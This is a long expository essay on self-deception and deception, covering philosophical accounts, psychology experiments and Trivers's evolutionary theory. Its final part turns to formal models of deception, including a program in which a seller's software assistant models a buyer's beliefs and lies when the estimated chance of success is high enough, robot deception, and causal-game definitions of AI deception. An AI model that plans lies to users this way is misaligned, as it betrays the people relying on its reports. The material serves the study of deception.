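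Kent Bach thinks the conditions leave out the effort of self-deception. In his view, a husband who believed in his wife's fidelity and never thought about it again would not count as self-deceived, however badly he had treated the evidence, because a self-deceiver has to keep pushing away a recurring thought. Critics such as Audi take this effort as a sign that the self-deceiver knows the truth at some level.

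Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to cause the same struggle. The philosopher Amélie Rorty described a cancer specialist, Dr Androvna, who denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that suggest she is leaving. She may really believe she is well while thinking there is a significant chance she is not. Similarly, someone who is 80 per cent sure her house will not burn down still buys insurance.

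According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele later added two conditions in response to such criticisms: the person consciously believes there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and she mistakenly thinks she has reasoned properly. The second answers an objection from Richard Holton. A woman who admits that she ignores bad news to protect a belief is wilfully ignorant, but Holton would not call her self-deceived, because she is not mistaken about herself.

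### Whether the result is a belief

Some philosophers think self-deceivers do not really believe what they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results, rushes off when her teacher tries to speak to her, and feels a pit in her stomach when he emails her.

Audi holds that Ellen knows she is doing badly and sincerely says the opposite without believing it. Tamar Gendler thinks people like Ellen are pretending. Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández suggest that Ellen believes she is doing badly but also believes, wrongly, that she believes she is doing well. Others hold that there is no definite answer to what she believes, or that her confidence rises and falls as her fears and the evidence change. All these proposals avoid the static puzzle because none of them has Ellen holding two firm, opposite beliefs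 about her grades at once.

Critics object that if Ellen knows she is doing badly, nobody has deceived her and she is only avoiding an unpleasant subject, which some writers call escapism. Funkhouser and Fernández can answer that Ellen does have a false belief, though it is about her own mind and not about biology. The objection is harder for Gendler to answer, because someone who pretends that all is well need not be wrong about anything.

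Defenders of these views make the same charge against their critics, saying that a person who wholeheartedly believes the falsehood, as Mele's self-deceivers often seem to, is deluded rather than self-deceived. Funkhouser has suggested that the disagreement is partly about which cases are typical.

One way to test what Ellen believes would be to ask her to bet a month's rent on passing biology. If she refused, she would show that she was not certain. But she would refuse whether she knew she was failing or merely suspected it, so the bet would not settle the argument between Audi and Mele. It would at least identify people who had convinced themselves completely, since they would accept it.

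### Voices and cold water

Most of these arguments rely on imaginary people. Two well-known experiments tried to show real people holding contradictory beliefs.

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, set four criteria for self-deception. The person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. They played recorded voices to 60 undergraduates, who had to say whether each voice was their own. They also measured bodily signs of recognition, such as changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. Some participants denied that their own voice was theirs but showed bodily signs of recognising it. Gur and Sackeim took the denial as evidence of one belief and the bodily response as evidence of the other.

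In a second experiment, Gur and Sackeim had another 60 undergraduates experience either success or failure before testing whether they could identify voices. Those who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, while those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often. Gur and Sackeim concluded that people who have just failed have a motive for not recognising themselves.

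*Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost exactly the same mismatch between what people say and how their skin responds when the voice is not their own. Mele notes that the study used the voices of acquaintances, which people presumably have much less reason to disown. The skin may therefore respond to any familiar voice, or to weaker cues than a person needs to form a belief. Sackeim himself later accepted that the skin response does not prove belief.

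The second experiment is better evidence of a motive, but it does not require two beliefs either. Failure may make people less ready to answer "that's me", so that they miss their own voice more often. Success may make them more ready to say it, so that they more often mistake other people's voices for their own.

Sackeim and Gur, replying to Mele in 1997, asked how anyone could stop processing threatening information without first recognising it as a threat. This is a reasonable question for any account in which self-deceivers need not hold the unwelcome belief. But people flinch from a sudden shadow before they have any idea what it is, so they may be able to detect a threat without forming a belief about it.

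In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the study was about the effects of rapid temperature changes on heart rate, and they kept their arms in the water for as long as they could stand it. Before the second immersion, the experimenters told some of them that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told the others that tolerating it for less time was.

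Holding out for longer cannot make anyone's heart healthier, but the students tended to shift their times in whichever direction they thought was a sign of a healthy heart. Most then denied having tried to. According to Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology website, 29 of the 38 students denied it, and 60 per cent of those 29 thought they had healthy hearts. That percentage would be more informative alongside the figure for the students who admitted trying, but there were only nine of them, so one person's answer would change their figure by 11 percentage points.

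Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied trying to change their times believed their denial but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele thinks the second belief isn't needed to explain what the students did. They wanted healthy hearts and believed a change would be a good sign. This desire and belief could have led them to hold out longer, or give up sooner, without any belief about what they were doing. He compares them to Ann, who goes to law school to win her parents' love but thinks she just wants to be a lawyer.

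Ariela Lazar, another commentator, objects that Ann's case differs from the students'. Ann is wrong about why she is going to law school, but she knows that she is going. Lazar argues that if the students changed their times to get a good result, they must have recognised at some level that they were changing them. This is a serious problem for Mele if the students acted for that reason. But the information might instead have changed how much the water hurt. A student who expected to tolerate more might have felt less pain, and would then be right to say that she had not tried to change her time. Some of the others may have tried and been too embarrassed to admit it.

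In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) later built a model of self-deception on the idea that people act to give themselves good news, and tested the model experimentally. They contrast the deflationary view with one that treats self-deception as similar to deceiving other people, with some part of the self actively manipulating information.

Irving Kirsch, in a commentary on Mele, also offers evidence of contradictory beliefs from hypnosis. He describes a study of 134 people who failed to bend an arm after a hypnotist suggested that it was rigid. Afterwards, 62 of them said both that they had tried to bend it and that they could have bent it if they had really wanted to. Kirsch thinks these people held conflicting beliefs without being aware of the conflict. The evidence for both beliefs is what people said, not a skin response. But someone who tried half-heartedly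 could truthfully say both things, so this study also falls short of what Gur and Sackeim were looking for.

### Wishful thinking, bias, delusion and illusion

Self-deception is closest to wishful thinking. It would have been wishful thinking if the buyer had assumed on her first day that the battery was sound, merely because she hoped so. After a month of short journeys and a mechanic's warning, she has much more evidence to explain away. For Mele, the two may differ only in how strong the contrary evidence is, so there is no sharp line between them. Bermúdez and others distinguish them sharply, holding that self-deceivers intend to acquire the belief and wishful thinkers do not. This difference would be very hard to observe, since the intention is usually hidden even from the person who has it.

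Ordinary or "cold" bias needs no motive. For example, people tend to think, wrongly, that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter. They make this mistake because words are easier to recall by their first letter, and hardly anyone cares which answer is true.

Cold bias is often hard to tell from self-deception in a particular person. In a survey of a million high school seniors that Mele cites, 25 per cent placed themselves in the top 1 per cent for getting along with others. At least 24 in 25 of them must have been wrong. Roy Baumeister and Karen Leith, also commenting on Mele, point out that a single student's claim may look reasonable, and that the bias shows only when someone adds the claims up. Even then, we cannot tell from the total how many students were flattering themselves and how many just knew more about their own friendships than about other people's.

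People with delusions are typically much more settled in their belief than self-deceivers. Someone with Capgras delusion is convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, and may go on saying so whatever the relative does to prove otherwise. The delusion can follow brain damage, and the patient need not want it to be true. But the boundary between delusion and self-deception depends on which account of self-deception is correct. If self-deceivers must know or suspect the truth, a self-deceiver who loses all doubt is now deluded instead. Under Mele's original four conditions, that person could be both deluded and self-deceived.

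Finally, an illusion does not depend on what anyone wants. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, even to people who have measured it and no longer believe that it changes size. By contrast, nothing about the buyer's car makes the battery look sound, and she would probably no longer believe it was sound if she stopped making excuses for it.

### What "self-induced" means

Bell set self-deception aside as "an entirely different matter" because nobody designs it to gain an advantage. This is true of Mele's typical self-deceivers, but not of Ike, who planned his diary entry as carefully as the ones he forged for his friends. An advantage also doesn't require conscious planning. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Bell also used the term loosely when he wrote, a page later, that he and Whaley "deceived themselves"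 about how common value-free research was, which sounds like ordinary optimism.

In their chapter on hoaxes and self-deception in art and science, Bell and Whaley award "first prize for sheer self-deception" to a nineteenth-century French autograph collector. He paid good money for what he took to be Cleopatra's love letters, even though they were written in French. The forger had been careful to use real papyrus.

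The forger deliberately deceived the collector, but whether the collector also deceived himself depends on why he was not bothered that the letters were in French. If he wanted the letters so badly that he found some excuse for the language, he meets Mele's conditions. If he had never wondered what language Cleopatra wrote in, he was merely ignorant. Bell and Whaley think that people who fall for forgeries usually have a strong need for what the forger offers, which makes the first explanation more likely.

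A false belief is self-induced if the person's own motives affect how she gathers or weighs the evidence, and this produces or sustains the belief. The buyer's belief began with what the seller's assistant told her, but it has become self-induced because she protects it from the mechanic's warning. This definition is more useful than "not caused by another agent", which would exclude the collector's error, which the forger helped cause, and include mistakes about the letter *r*, although nobody would call them self-deception. Bell and Whaley also describe scientists who try to discard discoveries that contradict an accepted theory, and these scientists can deceive themselves without any forger.

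On this reading, the collector's belief can be both self-induced and other-induced. Errors from cold bias fall under illusion in Whaley's scheme. Ike's belief is self-induced, but it is also the result of a deliberate deception aimed at his later self.

Audi raises a difficulty for any classification of errors by origin. He argues that a perfect copy of a self-deceived person would be self-deceived from the moment of its creation, before it had done anything with its evidence. Under Whaley's scheme, the copy's error would have to count as other-induced, at least until the copy first explained away unwelcome evidence.

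## Whether self-deception helps people deceive others

Robert Trivers suggested in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. If he was right, a seller who has convinced himself that a worn battery is reliable may be more dangerous to buyers than one who lies about it.

### Trivers's argument

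An animal that lived alone would gain nothing by misrepresenting the world to itself. Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, therefore looks for the benefit in dealings with others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can gain by deceiving others, but those who catch a deceiver often retaliate.
2. Conscious lying is stressful, and listeners can look for signs of stress in a speaker's eyes, voice and sweating palms.
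3. A speaker who does not realise that he is saying something false is not under this stress.
4. Listeners are therefore more likely to believe him.
5. If this gains him more than the false belief costs him, natural selection will favour a tendency to form such beliefs.

Trivers thinks that the mind also keeps the true information, but in the unconscious, where other people are slower to find it. As an example, he says that for at least 40 years he had been pocketing other people's pens and lighters without noticing at the time, so he could be honestly surprised if anyone challenged him. The habit sometimes worked against him, because he also stole the chalk he needed for his own lectures.

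Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, describe two further advantages. Someone who believes the falsehood he tells doesn't have to keep track of both the truth and a story, as a liar does, and he is likely to be punished less if the falsehood is discovered. They also apply the idea to people's general opinion of themselves. Someone who overrates his abilities will show more confidence than he should, and others may come to overrate him too.

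### What sincerity is worth

The second step is open to doubt, because people are poor at spotting lies. In an experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More*, viewers believed 56 per cent of truthful videos and 52 per cent of false ones. If a sincere falsehood is as convincing as the truth, a liar who came to believe his own story would be believed only 4 percentage points more often.

Suppose that a car seller makes an extra 3,000 dollars whenever he passes off a worn battery as sound. If believing that the battery is sound raised his chance of success by 0.04, the belief would be worth 0.04 × 3,000, or 120 dollars per customer. But if his confidence also led him to guarantee the battery, and one customer in fifty came back for a 6,000-dollar replacement, the guarantee would cost him an average of 120 dollars per customer and cancel the gain.

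Believing one's own claims may help more with deceiving others outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, point out that experiments may underestimate how well spouses, recruiters and loan officers detect lies. However, the psychologist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

Another difficulty is that a truth kept in the speaker's unconscious may still show. Trivers notes that in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiments, the people who denied their own voices had the strongest skin responses. Those responses come from sweating, one of the signs that self-deception should remove. This evidence is only suggestive, because the participants were not trying to fool anyone.

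Other critics accept that people overrate themselves but explain it differently, such as that it feels good or keeps them motivated. Von Hippel and others compared these explanations by following almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who were overconfident about their intelligence or athletic ability did not later have better mental health or better results. Those who were overconfident about athletics became more popular, but those overconfident about their intelligence did not. This is limited support for a social benefit.

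When people describe their own self-deceptions, they mostly give private motives such as well-being and self-confidence, according to *From Anecdotes to Real-Life Examples* (2025). This is only weak evidence against Trivers's claim that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, because people can have an evolved tendency without knowing why it evolved, just as they can eat out of hunger without knowing what hunger is for.

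### Convincing oneself first

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tested whether people who want to persuade others begin by persuading themselves. They asked 306 online participants to write a speech about a fictional man named Mark and offered a bonus that depended on how persuasive it was. Some had to make Mark seem likable, some had to make him unlikable, and the rest conveyed whatever impression they had formed.

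The participants first watched short videos of a man called Mark and could stop at any break between them. Some saw him return a wallet at the start and punch a friend at the end, while others saw the bad behaviour first. Participants who had to persuade others that Mark was likable stopped sooner if the flattering videos came first. They then liked him more themselves, and other participants found their speeches more convincing.

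Smith and colleagues controlled the order of the videos but not what participants thought of Mark. Participants who stopped watching early may have written better speeches because they had fewer awkward facts to work around, rather than because they were sincere. A written speech also doesn't reveal the writer's tone of voice or sweating palms, so the experiment could not show that sincerity works by hiding the signs of lying.

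Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found similar biases in how people judged their own test performance. Participants who expected to persuade others that they had done well overestimated their results more. Those who could gather information about their performance did so in a way that tended to bring good news. The researchers also found that the added confidence made participants more persuasive.

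In an experiment in Munich, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 participants an intelligence test in groups of four. They then told half of them, the "contestants", that they could earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers face to face that they had done well. Before the interviews, all participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and an honest estimate gave them a better chance of a prize. The contestants' estimates averaged 62.0 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for the others.

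That difference of 4.2 points is 0.23 standard deviations and only just significant (p = 0.049). It is no longer significant without one control participant, who gave an estimate of 5 per cent. But a follow-up with 400 new participants found a larger difference, 60.8 against 54.4 per cent, or 0.32 standard deviations.

Two of every four people are in the top two, so the average estimate should have been 50 per cent. People with nobody to persuade were already overconfident, by 7.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second. The prospect of persuading someone added another 4.2 and 6.4 points, respectively. Ordinary overconfidence therefore explains a good part of the contestants' overestimate, but not the difference between the two groups.

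To test whether confidence helps, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave the contestants feedback that had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so some became more confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then met four interviewers and told them, in one sentence, how likely he or she was to be in the top two. An extra point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. Confidence still had an effect after allowing for the number the contestant stated, so manner seems to have mattered as well as words.

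Together, these results imply a small benefit, since an extra 4.2 to 6.4 points of confidence would raise an interviewer's estimate by 1.3 to 2 points out of 100. The confidence in the interviews also came from random feedback, not from self-deception, so the results show that sincere confidence persuades whatever its source.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also taught some interviewers to spot lies, which should have made sincerity more valuable. But nearly all the contestants in those sessions happened to receive correct feedback, which made it hard to separate the effects of their confidence and their ability.

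### Debaters who believe their own side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 experienced debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers assigned the sides at random and gave debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters privately judged whether certain factual claims were true and estimated how likely each side was to win the same debate in other rooms.

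Debaters who had to argue for the motion gave 7.2 percentage points more credence to facts that favoured it than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. After an hour of listening to each other, the gaps were 5.1 and 7.9 points respectively. Before the debate, the side they were on had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities.

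These effects are real but much smaller than earlier research suggests. Averaged over the three measures, they are 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in seven laboratory studies of people who had to persuade or negotiate. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers choose especially divisive topics. They know of only one exact replication among those studies. In the original, from 1995, pairs of people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit, and those who knew their side before reading the evidence disagreed more about what was fair. The replication found an effect about half as large on average.

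The debates also give a rare measure of what such beliefs cost in money. Adjudicators, who had no side to defend, answered the same questions and had a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize for accuracy, against about 65 per cent for debaters. With a 50-euro prize, the debaters' bias therefore cost them about 2 euros each time, on average. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly reduce the bias.

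The benefit is less certain. Debaters whose beliefs fitted their side received slightly higher scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. The shift in factual beliefs was also still about 80 per cent as large on the second day of the competition, when it could no longer help anyone win the earlier debates.

### Self-deception or a by-product

These results might have a simpler explanation. Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that human reasoning developed to persuade others, and that people who look for arguments for one side end up convincing themselves as a by-product. The debaters did think of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. They accept that they cannot distinguish the by-product explanation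 from Trivers's with their study.

Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate self-deception from the effect of handling one-sided arguments. They compared people who had a financial incentive to persuade others about a social issue with people whose incentive was only to summarise the arguments for one side. People who are only summarising have no one to deceive, so if both groups' beliefs shift equally, the shift probably comes from handling one-sided arguments. Zhang and Rand (2025) published the study under a title that gives their conclusion, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

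This objection is strongest against the debating study, where everyone spent 15 minutes preparing a case. It is weaker against the Munich experiments, because the contestants gave their estimates before the interviews and had no speech to write. They may still have started rehearsing reasons why they had done well without being asked to.

### When the liar believes himself

Suppose a seller lies about worn batteries. Buyers notice his unease, so he begins to find reasons to distrust the batteries' bad readings, and eventually he is sure the batteries are sound. Von Hippel and Trivers would say that he now deceives buyers better. Wehofsits replies that the seller no longer deceives them at all, because a deceiver must intend to deceive and be aware of not really believing what he conveys. The seller is now only passing on his own distorted belief.

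So as self-deception takes hold, the deception it was helping disappears. Wehofsits argues that von Hippel and Trivers avoid a contradiction only by using "interpersonal deception" in two senses, one for the January lie and one for the sincere falsehood in June. This is a good criticism of how they describe their theory, but it doesn't refute their main prediction, because the seller may still sell more cars in June.

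Deceiving others can also support self-deception, but this raises a similar problem. In an example from Roy Dings, Eleanor drops the names of well-known authors, and the impression she makes helps her to think of herself as highly intellectual. If she knows that she is putting on an act, other people's admiration should not convince her. Wehofsits's solution is that the two kinds of deception alternate over time, each helping the other. Eleanor first deceives herself, then has to admit the truth, and then deceives other people instead. Later she forgets that she deceived them and takes their admiration as evidence that her original belief was right.

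### Classifying the sincere seller

The seller in June fits more than one category. His belief is self-deception, because he maintains it by explaining away bad readings. His claims to the buyer are unintended misleading, because he means to tell her the truth. Whether the case is also functional deception depends on why his belief persists.

If a car seller holds his false belief only because the truth would upset him, the buyers' errors are a side effect, and the deception is not functional. If the dealership keeps the sellers who convince customers and dismisses those who sound doubtful, beliefs like his persist there because they mislead, and all three labels apply. Trivers's hypothesis would make the deception functional in another way, since selection would have favoured a general tendency to believe whatever one needs others to believe. That tendency could have the function of misleading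 people even if a particular seller's false belief has never helped him sell a car.

The experiments indicate that people become more confident when they expect to persuade someone, and that confidence is persuasive. They do not establish that the function of this tendency is to persuade, meaning that it exists because it is persuasive. A tendency that arose as a by-product of something else could produce the same results.

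Anna Elisabetta Galeotti describes politicians who want to convince the public about a failing policy and also convince themselves. Wehofsits classes this as motivated but unintentional misleading, since a desire to convince people is not an intention to deceive them. The same is true of the seller, however badly he wants buyers to believe him, unless part of him still knows the truth, as Trivers supposes, and acts on it. If he praises the batteries to every customer but always steers his sister towards a different car, he may have an intention to deceive that he does not recognise. Wehofsits would not count this as deceiving others, because she requires awareness, but philosophers who accept unconscious intentions could.

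A seller could plan his own self-deception. Suppose he decides in January to read only favourable battery reports until he believes them, so that buyers will trust him. He is then like the car owner who forges a certificate for an honest dealer to repeat, except that the honest dealer is his own later self. The buyer's false belief in June comes from a deliberate deception that began in January, even though the seller is sincere when he speaks to her.

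Most self-deceivers have no such plan, but they may still be to blame for misleading others. Wehofsits compares them to drunk drivers, who are responsible for what they do on the road because they are responsible for getting drunk. Similarly, the seller is responsible for what he tells buyers in June to the extent that he could have stopped himself from explaining the readings away.

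## Representing deliberate and unintended misleading in formal models

The lying seller in January and the sincere seller in June can tell a buyer the same thing about the same battery and leave her with the same false belief. A formal model has to represent the difference between the two sellers precisely enough for a computer to use. Logicians do this by writing down what each agent believes and intends. Trained AI systems contain no such list, so researchers try to infer the systems' beliefs and intentions from their behaviour.

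### A notation for beliefs and intentions

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) uses three operators. Let *a* be the seller's software assistant, *b* the buyer and *s* the sentence "the battery is sound".

- B_a(s) means that the assistant believes that the battery is sound.
- C_ab(s) means that the assistant tells the buyer that the battery is sound.
- I_a(B_b(s)) means that the assistant intends the buyer to believe that the battery is sound.

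The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so B_a(¬s) means that the assistant believes that the battery is not sound.

B_b(s) is true if the battery is sound in every situation that fits what the buyer believes. If she thinks it might be sound or might be worn out, both kinds of situation fit, and neither B_b(s) nor B_b(¬s) is true. Under the logic's rules of inference, an agent who believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q. No agent believes a contradiction, and agents are aware of what they believe, intend and communicate.

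Sakama and colleagues define a lie as:

C_ab(s) ∧ B_a(¬s) ∧ I_a(B_b(s))

An assistant lies if it tells a buyer that a battery is sound (s), believes that it is not (B_a(¬s)), and intends her to believe that it is. If the assistant instead believes that the battery is sound (B_a(s)), the communication is sincere. If it believes neither s nor ¬s, the statement is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Sakama and colleagues prove that any statement a speaker intends the listener to believe is exactly one of these three kinds.

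Because a lie can fail to convince anyone, Sakama and colleagues add a causal arrow and describe deception by lying as a lie that causes the listener to believe it. They criticise an earlier formula by O'Neill because it has no causal part, so it would count a seller as a deceiver even if a friend convinced the buyer.

Their own formula has a gap too, because it does not require s to be false. It would count Sartre's prisoner as having deceived his captors about where his comrade was, even though what he told them was true.

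### The clause that separates the two categories

Firozabadi and colleagues, who worked on fraud in trade, used an operator E_a(p), meaning "a brings it about that p". We can use it to write both of Whaley's categories. Let M stand for B_a(¬s) ∧ I_a(B_b(s)), which means that the assistant a believes s is false and intends the buyer b to believe s.

- Deliberate deception: ¬s ∧ E_a(B_b(s)) ∧ M
- Unintended misleading: ¬s ∧ E_a(B_b(s)) ∧ ¬M

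In both, the battery is not sound and the assistant has brought the buyer to believe that it is. Only M separates them.

Writing M more briefly as I_a(B_b(s) ∧ ¬s), meaning that the assistant intends her to be wrong, would imply that the assistant intends the battery to be worn out, when it would probably prefer a good one. This follows because, in this logic, an agent who intends two things together also intends each separately.

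The first two versions of the battery case now look like this:

- The assistant misreports a correct reading: ¬s ∧ C_ab(s) ∧ E_a(B_b(s)) ∧ I_a(B_b(s)) ∧ B_a(¬s)
- The assistant passes on a faulty reading: ¬s ∧ C_ab(s) ∧ E_a(B_b(s)) ∧ I_a(B_b(s)) ∧ B_a(s)

The formulas differ by a single negation sign, in what the assistant believes. The assistant intends the buyer to believe that the battery is sound in both cases, so I_a(B_b(s)) alone cannot distinguish deception from an honest error. M can also fail in the other half, or because the speaker has no opinion:

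| Case | Believes s is false | Intends her to believe s | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports a correct reading | Yes | Yes | Deliberate deception |
| Passes on a faulty reading | No, believes s | Yes | Unintended misleading |
| Cuts the battery line to fit a phone screen | Yes | No | Unintended misleading |
| Says "sound" without looking | No, believes neither | Yes | Unintended misleading about the battery |

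Sakama and colleagues would instead classify the last case as deception by bullshitting. We could follow them by replacing B_a(¬s) in M with the weaker ¬B_a(s). The two versions of Carson's definition differ in the same way.

Even with the stricter M, the reckless speaker usually deceives the buyer about his own beliefs. Because agents in this logic are aware of their own beliefs, he believes that he does not believe s. If he intends to make her think that he believes s, and succeeds, he meets the formula for deliberate deception with B_a(s) in place of s. The same substitution covers Sartre's prisoner. Sakama and colleagues use a similar substitution for a crime boss who has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He cannot expect the agent to believe this, but he can intend the agent to think that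 the boss believes it.

The operator E records that the assistant brought about the belief, but not how. If we know that the assistant lied to the buyer, we might infer that she now believes the lie, and then have to withdraw that inference when we learn that she owns a battery meter. Sakama and Caminada point out that reasoning about deception is "inherently nonmonotonic", meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable without it.

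Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, uses a different kind of logic, which treats a lie as an action that changes one state of belief into another. Suppose the buyer thinks that the battery may be sound or worn out. If she trusts the assistant, hearing "sound" removes the situations in which the battery is worn out from those she considers possible, but the assistant still considers them possible. If she was already sure that the battery was worn out, removing those situations would leave her with none, so the model also needs a rule for how she changes her mind.

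### A program that plans a deception

Sellers usually want a customer to act as well as to believe something. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, a salesperson wants a customer to buy a product and believes that the customer will buy it if it is of high quality. He believes that the product is not of high quality, but tells the customer that it is. He has worked backwards from the sale to a statement that would lead to it.

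Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program. Applied to the car, it would work as follows:

1. The assistant stores a model of the buyer's beliefs, which includes the rule "if the battery is sound, the car is worth the full price".
2. She asks whether the battery is sound. The assistant can answer "sound" or "worn out".
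3. For each answer, it adds the answer to its model of her beliefs and works out what she would conclude.
4. It finds that "sound" would lead her to the conclusion it wants, that the car is worth the full price.
5. It estimates the chance that the lie will work. If the chance is high enough, it lies, and otherwise it tells the truth.

Steps 1 and 3 correspond to two theories of how people understand each other. In one, people have a stock of beliefs about other minds, and in the other, they imagine being someone else and work through that person's reasoning. Sarkadi and colleagues use both theories, and do not attribute a false belief to deception if the speaker had no model of the listener. An assistant that says "sound" only because training reinforced the word would therefore not be a deceiver. Sarkadi's later overview, *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), similarly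 distinguishes chatbots that follow a script from agents that reason about how their messages change other minds.

The program makes the estimate in step 5 by multiplying the target's trust in the deceiver, the deceiver's skill at reading that trust, and the deceiver's confidence in its model of the target. In the worked example these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives about 0.26. A "reckless" deceiver lies if the result is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75. Similarly, a "credulous" target believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, and a "sceptical" one only if it is at least 0.75. A target whose trust is below its threshold believes the opposite of the answer.

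With these numbers, the four possible pairings come out like this:

| | Credulous buyer | Sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless assistant | It says "sound", and she believes it | It says "sound", and she concludes that the battery is worn out |
| Cautious assistant | It says "worn out", and she believes it | It says "worn out", and she concludes that the battery is sound |

The sceptical buyer is right when the assistant lies and wrong when it tells the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues call her error in the second case "unintended deception". In the terms used here it is unintended misleading. The assistant wanted her to think that the battery was sound, but it told the truth because it expected a lie to fail, not to produce that belief. The program does not model her distrust. If it did, the assistant could have said "worn out" in order to be disbelieved, as Pavel did with Trofim, and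 the same words would have been deliberate deception.

The result also depends on the assumption that a distrustful listener believes the opposite of what she hears. A real buyer who distrusts the assistant might ignore it and pay for a test, which would avoid the error, so the program is weak evidence that scepticism is dangerous. The thresholds are also assumptions. Multiplying the three numbers treats them as independent, but an agent that reads trust well probably also has a better model of the target.

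Sakama and colleagues propose maxims for choosing between several messages that would all work. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, and it should not lie more than its goal requires. If agents followed these maxims, a buyer who caught an agent telling a half-truth could still hope that it would not lie, while an agent that lied would presumably also be willing to use the other three tactics. But a dishonest agent has little reason to follow the maxims when a lie is safer than a half-truth.

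### Robots playing hide-and-seek

Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at Georgia Tech, tested a planned deception with physical robots in work published in 2011, in which one robot had to hide from another. According to Sakama and colleagues, the hiding robot used game theory to decide whether the situation called for deception, based on the expected outcome. Wagner and Arkin required that the robots' interests conflict and that the hider gain from misleading the seeker.

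Coloured markers stood along the path to each of three hiding places. A robot that drove down a path knocked some over, which left a trail. The hider had a model of what the seeker would infer from each pattern of fallen markers. It drove towards one hiding place, knocked down the markers on that path, then turned and hid somewhere else, and the seeker followed the false trail.

The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. The other five failed for mechanical reasons, because the hider did not knock over the right markers. The experiment did not test whether the hider could outwit a suspicious opponent, since Wagner and Arkin had built the seeker to trust the trail. A seeker that ignored the markers and searched one place at random would have missed the hider two times in three, not much less than the 75 per cent achieved by deception. The hider benefited mainly by not leaving an honest trail,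 which would have led the seeker to it.

The robots are easy to classify. The hider's program contains a model of the seeker, a prediction of what the seeker will infer and a choice based on that prediction, so anyone can read the program to see whether the hider meant to mislead the seeker.

### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

Trained systems are harder to classify because nobody writes their beliefs into them. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, none of which is labelled as a belief such as "the buyer thinks the battery is sound". *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore defines belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances.

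A structural causal game is a diagram with equations attached. It has nodes for chance events, for each agent's decisions and for each agent's payoffs. Solid arrows show what influences what, and dotted arrows show what an agent can observe when it decides. Each agent chooses the policy that gives it the highest expected payoff. The definitions are:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known that the statement was false.
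- An agent intends to influence something if that influence is the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided differently if the effect were already secure.
- A signaller deceives a target if it intends to bring about the target's decision and the target has a false belief that the signaller does not share.

Their main example is the war game, in which a weak player wants its opponent not to attack. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat, and the target then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

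In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, because it escapes attack. It would get 1 point by retreating, because the target would attack. Not attacking a signaller that defends is the right choice for the target nine times in ten.

A weak signaller that defends deceives the target. The target acts as though it knew that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked had it known that the signaller was weak, so it has a false belief. If the target were never going to attack, the signaller could have retreated and collected its extra point, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The signaller would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour shows no belief that it is strong.

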